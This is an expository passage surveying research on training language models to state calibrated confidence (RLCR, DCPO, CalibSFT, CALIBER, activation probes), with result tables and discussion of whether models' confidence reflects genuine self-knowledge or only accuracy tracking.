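Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from some questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on other sets | AUROC | ECE |
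|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness, plus a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Joint reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The joint reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and greatly improved calibration. On the other datasets it gave the best accuracy and the best confidence estimates, although its calibration error of 0.21 was still large. The classifier was a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned to judge the first model's answers, so it did not lack capacity.

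Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why the jointly trained model's confidence held up better on unfamiliar questions. The model reasons about its uncertainty in writing. It has to keep adjusting its confidence during training as its answers improve. And because one network produces both the answer and the confidence, it can use representations from solving the problem to judge the solution.

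In the last suggestion, working out the answer helps the network estimate its confidence, which the second-order model of confidence would also allow. This sounds like the integral view, but in that view uncertainty helps the network work out the answer.

The results on maths are also less favourable to sharing. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems, the jointly trained model had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier. It caught up when they first fine-tuned it on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

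The method does not always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar reward applied to Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. After 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

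### The case for separate rewards

Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration makes the two goals conflict. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. It answers "Canberra" 60% of the time with 95% confidence, and "Sydney" 40% of the time with 85% confidence. The model is overconfident, because its average confidence is 91% but it is right only 60% of the time. Training for accuracy makes "Canberra" more likely, but one way to lower the average confidence is to make "Sydney" more likely, because the model gives that answer with less confidence.

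They express this as a product of two gradients, the directions in which training would change the network's weights to improve accuracy and calibration:

accuracy gradient · calibration gradient = −s × Cov(correctness, confidence)

Here s is the rate at which the calibration loss grows as confidence rises, and Cov is the covariance across the model's possible responses. (The product uses a measure of distance suited to probability distributions.) A negative result means the two goals conflict. This happens when the model is overconfident, which makes s positive, and its right answers also tend to come with more confidence than its wrong ones. If the model is underconfident instead, s is negative and the goals agree.

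The derivation also depends on treating the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence, although training changes both. In the example, moving ten percentage points of probability from "Sydney" to "Canberra" raises average confidence from 91% to 92% but raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, so overconfidence shrinks from 31 points to 22. RLCR's reward reflects this because it scores every response against its own outcome. Its confidence term deducts 0.0025 for "Canberra" at 95% and 0.72 for "Sydney" at 85%, so it also favours "Canberra". The conflict that Ma and colleagues derive holds for a loss that compares average confidence with a fixed accuracy, but it doesn't apply directly to the method they criticise.

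The joint reward has a different weakness, which is that being right matters much less when the stated confidence is low. At a stated confidence of q, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one, so the gap is 1.8 points at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. This could slow learning on hard problems, although training usually offsets some of the effect by rescaling rewards within each group of attempts at a question.

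Ma and colleagues' alternative is *decoupled calibration policy optimization* (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. One reward, based on correctness, applies to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward applies to the confidence. During training, a mask lets each reward change the probabilities of only its own tokens. The model can't earn credit for its confidence by changing its answer, so training no longer rewards deliberately wrong answers.

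The confidence target is the average of the current attempt's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of eight attempts that were right. If six of the eight were right, the target is 0.875 after a right answer and 0.375 after a wrong one. The share varies less than a single outcome, which makes training more stable.

They trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on five sets of competition and textbook maths problems:

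| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training, while RLCR lost about four points. The correctness-only model also loses three points when it has to state its confidence, so the prompt may explain part of RLCR's loss. But RLCR also did worse on programming problems. On one set it solved 26.7%, compared with 31.4% for DCPO and 32.0% for correctness-only training. With Llama-3.1-8B on textbook maths, RLCR scored 28.8%, DCPO 36.5% and correctness-only training 36.3%.

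Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce the loss of accuracy when they trained the same model with both methods in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. On eight sets of maths problems, accuracy was 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with correctness-only training. On eight sets from other subjects, all three scored about 44%. They allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 3,000 in the original study, and filtered the training questions differently. The loss therefore seems to depend on the training set-up, not on joint rewards as such.

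DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed, because it uses absolute error, which Tan and colleagues point out isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and has no signal that separates its right attempts from its wrong ones. Its target confidence is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. The best confidence to state is then the median target, 0.85, whereas squared error would make it the average, 0.70.

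### Better calibration with worse discrimination

A model's calibration error can fall while its confidence becomes a poorer guide to which answers are right. Wang and colleagues tracked three methods during training: RLCR, DCPO and CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before its answer. Calibration error fell from between 24% and 26% to between 8% and 14%, as the models' confidence moved closer to their average accuracy. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also fell, from between 71% and 74% to between 64% and 68%.

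Wang and colleagues trace this to the confidence levels the models use before training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses a model produces, and they prove that it pushes the model towards a given confidence level in proportion to how often the model already states it.

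Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right and states only two confidence levels, 95% and 40%. If it states 40% on one attempt in a hundred, training pushes it towards that level about 25 times more weakly than if it stated both equally often. Training can lower the average error more easily by shifting the model among a few levels it already uses often than by teaching it to use rare ones. During training, the models used fewer than 5.3 different levels on average in eight attempts at a question.

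Their remedy, *CalibSFT*, adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model is right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for its right answers and 0.3 for its wrong ones. They choose the training examples so that every confidence level appears equally often. They train the model to state the target confidence after every answer, but to imitate the reasoning only from right answers, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

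| Training | Accuracy, maths | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other subjects | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 71.9% | 34.4% | 45.4% | 65.7% | 46.9% |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 79.9% | 14.2% | 46.4% | 61.2% | 25.5% |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 82.4% | 14.5% | 44.0% | 69.4% | 31.2% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 86.3% | 8.6% | 45.7% | 71.3% | 18.2% |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 78.2% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 68.1% | 32.4% |
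| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 85.1% | 10.4% | 44.8% | 72.8% | 17.3% |

CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for both RLCR and DCPO without lowering accuracy. Even without CalibSFT, both methods discriminated better than the untrained model on these test questions, even though AUROC had fallen during training. Training used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. If Wang and colleagues measured AUROC on those questions, the model would have had fewer obviously easy or hopeless questions to tell apart, which could explain the difference.

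Confidence rewards can also improve discrimination during a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested four such rewards on a 7-billion-parameter agent that estimated its chance of success as it worked. All four raised AUROC in the early steps by 0.05 to 0.10. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to its success rate of 0.057 over all steps. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore came from learning that it usually failed, but that alone could not have raised AUROC.

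### Asking before and after reasoning

A model's success rate on a question differs from the correctness of one particular answer, but DCPO and CalibSFT average the two into one target. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates them by having the model state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. If six of eight attempts at a question are right, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 on every attempt. The target for the second is 1 on the six right attempts and 0 on the two wrong ones.

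Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with simplified versions of other methods, all trained on the same maths problems. Their version of DCPO leaves out the masks, so it tests the blended target but not the separation of rewards. With their 7-billion-parameter model, CALIBER had a calibration error of 0.028, against 0.059 for the simplified DCPO and 0.092 for RLCR. It also had the highest AUROC, 0.806. Its accuracy was 78.0%, slightly below the 78.9% from correctness-only training. RLCR reached 78.6%, which is further evidence that a joint reward needn't lower accuracy much.

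A low calibration error can be misleading. With a 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER and a simplified CoCA had almost the same calibration error (0.022 and 0.023), but CALIBER's AUROC was 0.797 and the simplified CoCA's was 0.508. The model trained with the simplified CoCA stated nearly the same confidence for every answer.

To check whether matching the targets to the two moments mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. On familiar maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. On all three unfamiliar sets of questions, both models had lower calibration error with the matched targets. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model also revised its first confidence estimate in the right direction, raising it by 5 points on average when its answer was right and lowering it by 4 when it was wrong.

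The first estimate is particularly relevant to the integral view because it is in the text while the model reasons, so it could affect the answer. A model that starts by writing "30%" might check its work more carefully. CALIBER's slightly lower accuracy doesn't suggest such a benefit, but the model may already have had the same information in its activations. A direct test would be to replace the model's "30%" with "90%" and check whether it then reasons less carefully or makes more mistakes.

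### Leaving the model's words alone

The third option is to train the model only to answer well, and to estimate its confidence separately. If the network's weights stay fixed, estimating confidence can't change the model's answers, so the two goals don't conflict.

How well a separate estimator works depends on its inputs. Damani and colleagues' linear probe, on the last layer of the correctness-trained model, had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA. Ma and colleagues' separate estimator had an AUROC of only 0.575 on maths, and they concluded that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations. But their estimator used only token probabilities, so it couldn't show what had happened inside the network.

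Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted models' success better from internal activations than from token probabilities. They studied three models that worked on programming tasks over several turns by running commands and reading the output. Their probe took the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the task and predicted whether the model would succeed. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model working with databases, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for token probabilities and 0.74 for a classifier that used changes in those probabilities over the task. In all nine combinations of model and task, the best predictor used internal activations. They didn't compare the probes with stated confidence, so the study doesn't show that a probe predicts success better than a model trained to state its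 confidence.

Adding a confidence output can make a network less accurate if the two are trained together. *SAVOR* (2026) used a reward for calibrated confidence to train a model that answers questions about images. When the model's confidence came as a number from a new output layer instead of in words, calibration improved slightly but accuracy fell noticeably. Removing the calibration reward left accuracy largely unchanged but raised calibration error from 0.085 to 0.268.

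A probe also doesn't change what the model writes, so an overconfident answer can still mislead readers unless the developer shows the probe's estimate beside it or uses the estimate to withhold doubtful answers.

### What success says about the network

In Wang and colleagues' runs without CalibSFT, training on correctness alone and training with each of five confidence rewards gave maths accuracies within about two points of one another, but calibration errors ranged from 12% to 32%. Developers can evidently change a model's *stated* confidence a great deal with little effect on how often it is right, as the separable view predicts.

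As with temperature scaling, this is weak evidence about how the network reaches its answers, because training could change how the network reports an internal estimate of uncertainty without changing the estimate. DCPO's masks don't rule this out, because although they apply the two rewards to different tokens, both rewards still update the same network.

Gains in accuracy from joint training are equally ambiguous. Damani and colleagues' jointly trained model was 2.3 points more accurate than the correctness-only model on unfamiliar questions. Its written analysis can't be the reason, because the analysis comes after the answer, and accuracy stayed at 56.5% when they left it out. But even without it, the model wrote about a quarter more text than the correctness-only model, so it may have been more accurate only because it reasoned for longer. Losses in accuracy such as those Ma and colleagues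 found aren't evidence for either view, because any two tasks trained in one network can interfere with each other.

A more informative experiment would train a model only to state lower confidence, then give it conflicting sources that differ in reliability. If it weighed the sources as before, the training would have changed only its stated confidence. If it relied less on its own knowledge and more on reliable sources, its stated confidence and its reasoning would probably use the same estimate of uncertainty.

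## What models learn when trained to state their confidence

Training can make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. The model may have learned to report something about its own state, such as how strongly it favours "Canberra" over "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Or it may have learned that it usually gets geography questions right, which anyone could find out by marking its answers. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart on questions like those in the training set. They lead to different stated confidence when the subject changes, and when the model strongly favours a wrong answer.

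### Tracking accuracy or consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories absent from the training set. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, a linear probe on the last layer reached 0.73. Training may not explain the whole rise, because the researchers also switched from stated confidence to a probe, and probes often outperform stated confidence even in models without this training.

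They then compared the trained confidence with two quantities, both calculated from the probabilities p_i that the original model gave to the M options:

accuracy = the probability of the correct option

consistency = 1 + (Σ p_i log p_i) / log M

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives Canberra 97% and three other cities 1% each. Its accuracy on that question is 0.97 and its consistency is 0.88. If it gives Sydney the 97% instead, its consistency is still 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01.

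On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The likely reason is how much the test questions differed from the training data. The arithmetic test problems fell between easier and harder problems in the training set, while medical test topics such as ophthalmology were new. When models were trained on arithmetic, their stated confidence followed their accuracy on arithmetic but their consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

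Qwen's trained confidence on the medical questions also never fell below 25%, the chance level for four options, although its accuracy often did. This makes sense if the model takes its own probabilities at face value. If it treats each option i as having a probability p_i of being correct, the accuracy it should expect is

Σ p_i × p_i

With four options, this is at least 0.25. In the example above it is 0.94, whether the model assigns 97% to Canberra or Sydney. A lower expectation would require evidence against the option the model rates most probable, and with that evidence it would probably have rated another option highest.

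Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They call accuracy tracking "third-person", because the model learns about its performance as an outside observer would. Consistency tracking appeared earlier in training. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network, consistency tracking persisted while accuracy tracking largely disappeared, so the probe wasn't just reading consistency off the output.

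These results suggest that a network may be unable to detect errors it makes consistently. The error-detection experiments on Gemma give some reason for less pessimism, because Gemma rejected about a third of its wrong answers when it saw them again, and its token probabilities didn't predict which ones. But Gemma was judging answers it had already given, while the models trained to state their confidence had to judge before answering. Their training also left them unable to answer questions, so in effect one network was predicting the accuracy of another that had started out identical.

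### New subjects and new tasks

If consistency is what carries over to new subjects, training should still help there, but less than on the subjects used in training. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found roughly this in GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how many agreed, and set the target confidence to how often the model was right at that level of agreement. If the model was right 60% of the time when nine answers in ten agreed, its target for those questions was 60%.

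The gains were large on new questions from the training subjects. For GPT-4.1-mini on school maths, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The table shows how the same model did on subjects it hadn't trained on. "Both tasks" means the model also practised choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

| Test questions | AUROC: before | Confidence only | Both tasks | ECE: before | Confidence only | Both tasks |
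|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Discrimination improved everywhere, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. Its questions invite common misconceptions, which a model can repeat every time, so agreement between answers may be weaker evidence there that they are correct.

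Training models to state a percentage didn't reliably make them better at choosing between two questions, or the reverse. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. If training had improved a single internal estimate of uncertainty used for both tasks, the models should have improved at both. Training may instead have improved only how the models turn that estimate into a particular kind of report. Training on both tasks together helped GPT-4.1-mini with both, but it left Llama slightly worse at choosing between questions than training on that task alone.

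### What changes inside the network

Guo, Gu and colleagues looked for these changes directly in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026). They trained one version of a model to state its confidence after answering factual questions, using the same reward as RLCR. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.23, so the model had learned more than its average success rate.

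They trained another version to write a marker, "uncertain", whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The rewards were:

- right answer, no marker: 5
- right answer with a marker: 3.5
- wrong answer with a marker: 0
- wrong answer, no marker: −2

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is 3.5p with the marker and 7p − 2 without it, so using the marker is better when p is below 57%. After training, 59% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line also rose, from 59% to almost 100%. If responses without that line all counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 29% after, so the marker probably didn't improve the model's reasoning.

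Guo and colleagues compared each version with the original model using *centred kernel alignment*, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same examples. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical. For the version that stated its confidence, the score stayed close to 1 in every layer, and next-token probabilities changed almost only at the confidence digit. For the version with the marker, the score fell steadily through the later layers, and probabilities also changed at the words around the marker. The two kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places.

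Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpened a structure the model already had, whereas the marker required a new internal state. The line-break experiments support the first conclusion, since Gemma computed a confidence signal without any such training. That conclusion also fits the separable view, because the stated number changed a great deal while the text before it hardly changed. However, centred kernel alignment mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a small change in a direction that strongly affects the output.

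### Do models know their own abilities?

A model could read its confidence from an internal signal without knowing anything about its own abilities, if that signal measured only how hard a question is for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this on 20 models and six sets of questions in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They define *individuated metacognition* as a model's ability to judge, without attempting a question, whether it can answer it, beyond what a sense of difficulty shared with other models would explain.

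Moran and Whiting asked each model to answer yes or no to whether it could answer each question. Suppose one model answers yes when asked whether it can name Australia's capital, and another answers no. If these answers reflect each model's own abilities, the first model should be more likely to name the capital correctly. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting measured how closely differences in the yes-or-no answers matched differences in performance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. The average was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad maths.

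Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. If a strong model usually says "yes" and a weak one usually says "no", the more confident of the two will tend to be right, even if their answers carry no information about particular questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every set except one of maths problems, where it came mainly from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before answering, so in those cases they weren't judging their ability without trying.

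On general knowledge, the models mostly agreed about which questions were hard but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said "no". Their shared estimate of difficulty had a correlation of 0.59 with actual difficulty, which fell to 0.23 when the questions on which nearly all the models agreed were excluded. Removing the easiest and hardest questions would weaken almost any correlation, so the comparison between pairs is the stronger evidence.

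In six of seven cases, the models' average opinion was also a better predictor of whether a given model would be right than that model's own judgement. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the average had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the model's own judgement. But averaging 20 models cancels out much of their individual noise, so a model could still have some private information that the average lacks.

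### Signs of private knowledge

Moran and Whiting tested only what the models said, and their comparison between pairs used a single yes or no per question. A weak private signal might rarely turn a "no" into a "yes", so this test could miss it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such a signal in activations. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over all the questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had also found that models were no better at predicting their own correctness than at predicting another model's.

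Ashuach and colleagues point out that two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, so signs that one will fail also predict that the other will. They therefore tested the probes on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, which made up about a fifth of the factual questions. On those factual questions, probes of a model's own activations did better than the best rival probe, closing about 5% of the gap between it and a perfect score. They had no advantage in maths.

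This test may exaggerate the effect. On these questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any information in the other model's activations about its own success is misleading about the first model's. But this can happen only if the activations hold such information. The advantage also grew from the middle layers onwards, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving facts it happens to remember.

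Training may bring some of this knowledge out. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. They rewarded a model with one point for a right answer and another for a correct "yes" or "no" about its knowledge. They scored self-knowledge as

d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong)

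where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that says "yes" to 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong scores about 1. A model whose replies are unrelated to its knowledge scores 0. Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.29 to 1.02.

On trivia, the model might have improved by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Park and colleagues taught a smaller model the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then gave it the same confidence training on real trivia. Its self-knowledge score on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never been trained to judge whether it knew those facts. It may only have recognised the questions it had seen, but that would still be information about itself, since no other model had studied the same half.

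*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) suggests how the sceptical and positive results might fit together. Kim and Moon asked models that read images how well they would do at tasks such as counting objects or reading charts. They then measured how well each model's predictions matched its strengths and weaknesses relative to other models. The average correlation was 0.12, too small to rule out chance. It rose to 0.26 when they instead used the probabilities that the models gave to their own answers on just five questions per task. So some information about a model's particular weaknesses emerges once it starts answering.

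Kim and Moon also trained models to predict their own accuracy. On new kinds of task, the models learned how well they did overall but not which tasks were harder for them. Given two new tasks, they picked the harder one only 48% to 68% of the time. Models trained on another model's results did just as well. This resembles the third-person learning that Yax and colleagues describe, which also failed to carry over to unfamiliar questions.

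### Faithfulness and accuracy

These results leave developers to choose between training for *faithful* and *accurate* confidence reports. A report is faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, and accurate if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in nine out of ten attempts, and is right 60% of the time on questions where nine out of ten attempts agree. Stating 90% confidence would faithfully reflect how consistently it gives that answer but would be overconfident, while stating 60% would be accurate but not faithful.

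Steyvers and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4.1-mini to state the share of its answers that agreed, and another to state the accuracy that usually goes with that share. On academic questions, the first had a calibration error of 0.31 and the second 0.05. Their AUROCs were similar, at 0.65 and 0.68, because converting agreement into accuracy changes the confidence values more than their order.

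The conversion depends on answers that have been marked correct or incorrect, and the TruthfulQA result suggests it may be wrong for a new subject. If the model reports its confidence faithfully, readers have to do the conversion themselves, and a reader with no record of the model's past answers would take 90% to mean a 90% chance of being correct.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models mainly for faithfulness. The models attached a confidence to every sentence, and the main reward depended on how closely that confidence matched the agreement among sampled answers. Smaller rewards covered correctness, calibration and format.

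The new element is that the model also predicts how faithful its own confidence reports are. If three of its four sentences have faithful confidence, the true score is 0.75. If the model predicts P and the true score is F, its self-judgement earns

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

A prediction of 0.75 gives a Z of 1, and a prediction of 0.25 gives a Z of 0.75. When a response is more faithful than the average for that question, training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z. So among faithful responses, the model learns most from those it judged most accurately. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the Brier score measures how well the agreement among a model's answers predicts whether they are right.

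| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Brier | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

Both models became much more faithful than GPT-5, which scored 0.61, although they trained on only one set of trivia questions. For Llama, however, the method that produced the most faithful reports of uncertainty left that uncertainty, as measured by agreement, a poorer guide to correctness than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

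Agreement among answers is also only a stand-in for what happens inside the network. Gemma's activations contained signs that some of its first-choice answers were wrong. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten but has an internal signal that the answer is wrong. An honest confidence report would be low, but a reward for matching agreement pushes the report towards 90%. Liu and colleagues' smaller reward for calibration would push it back down, but only in training, where someone has marked the answers.
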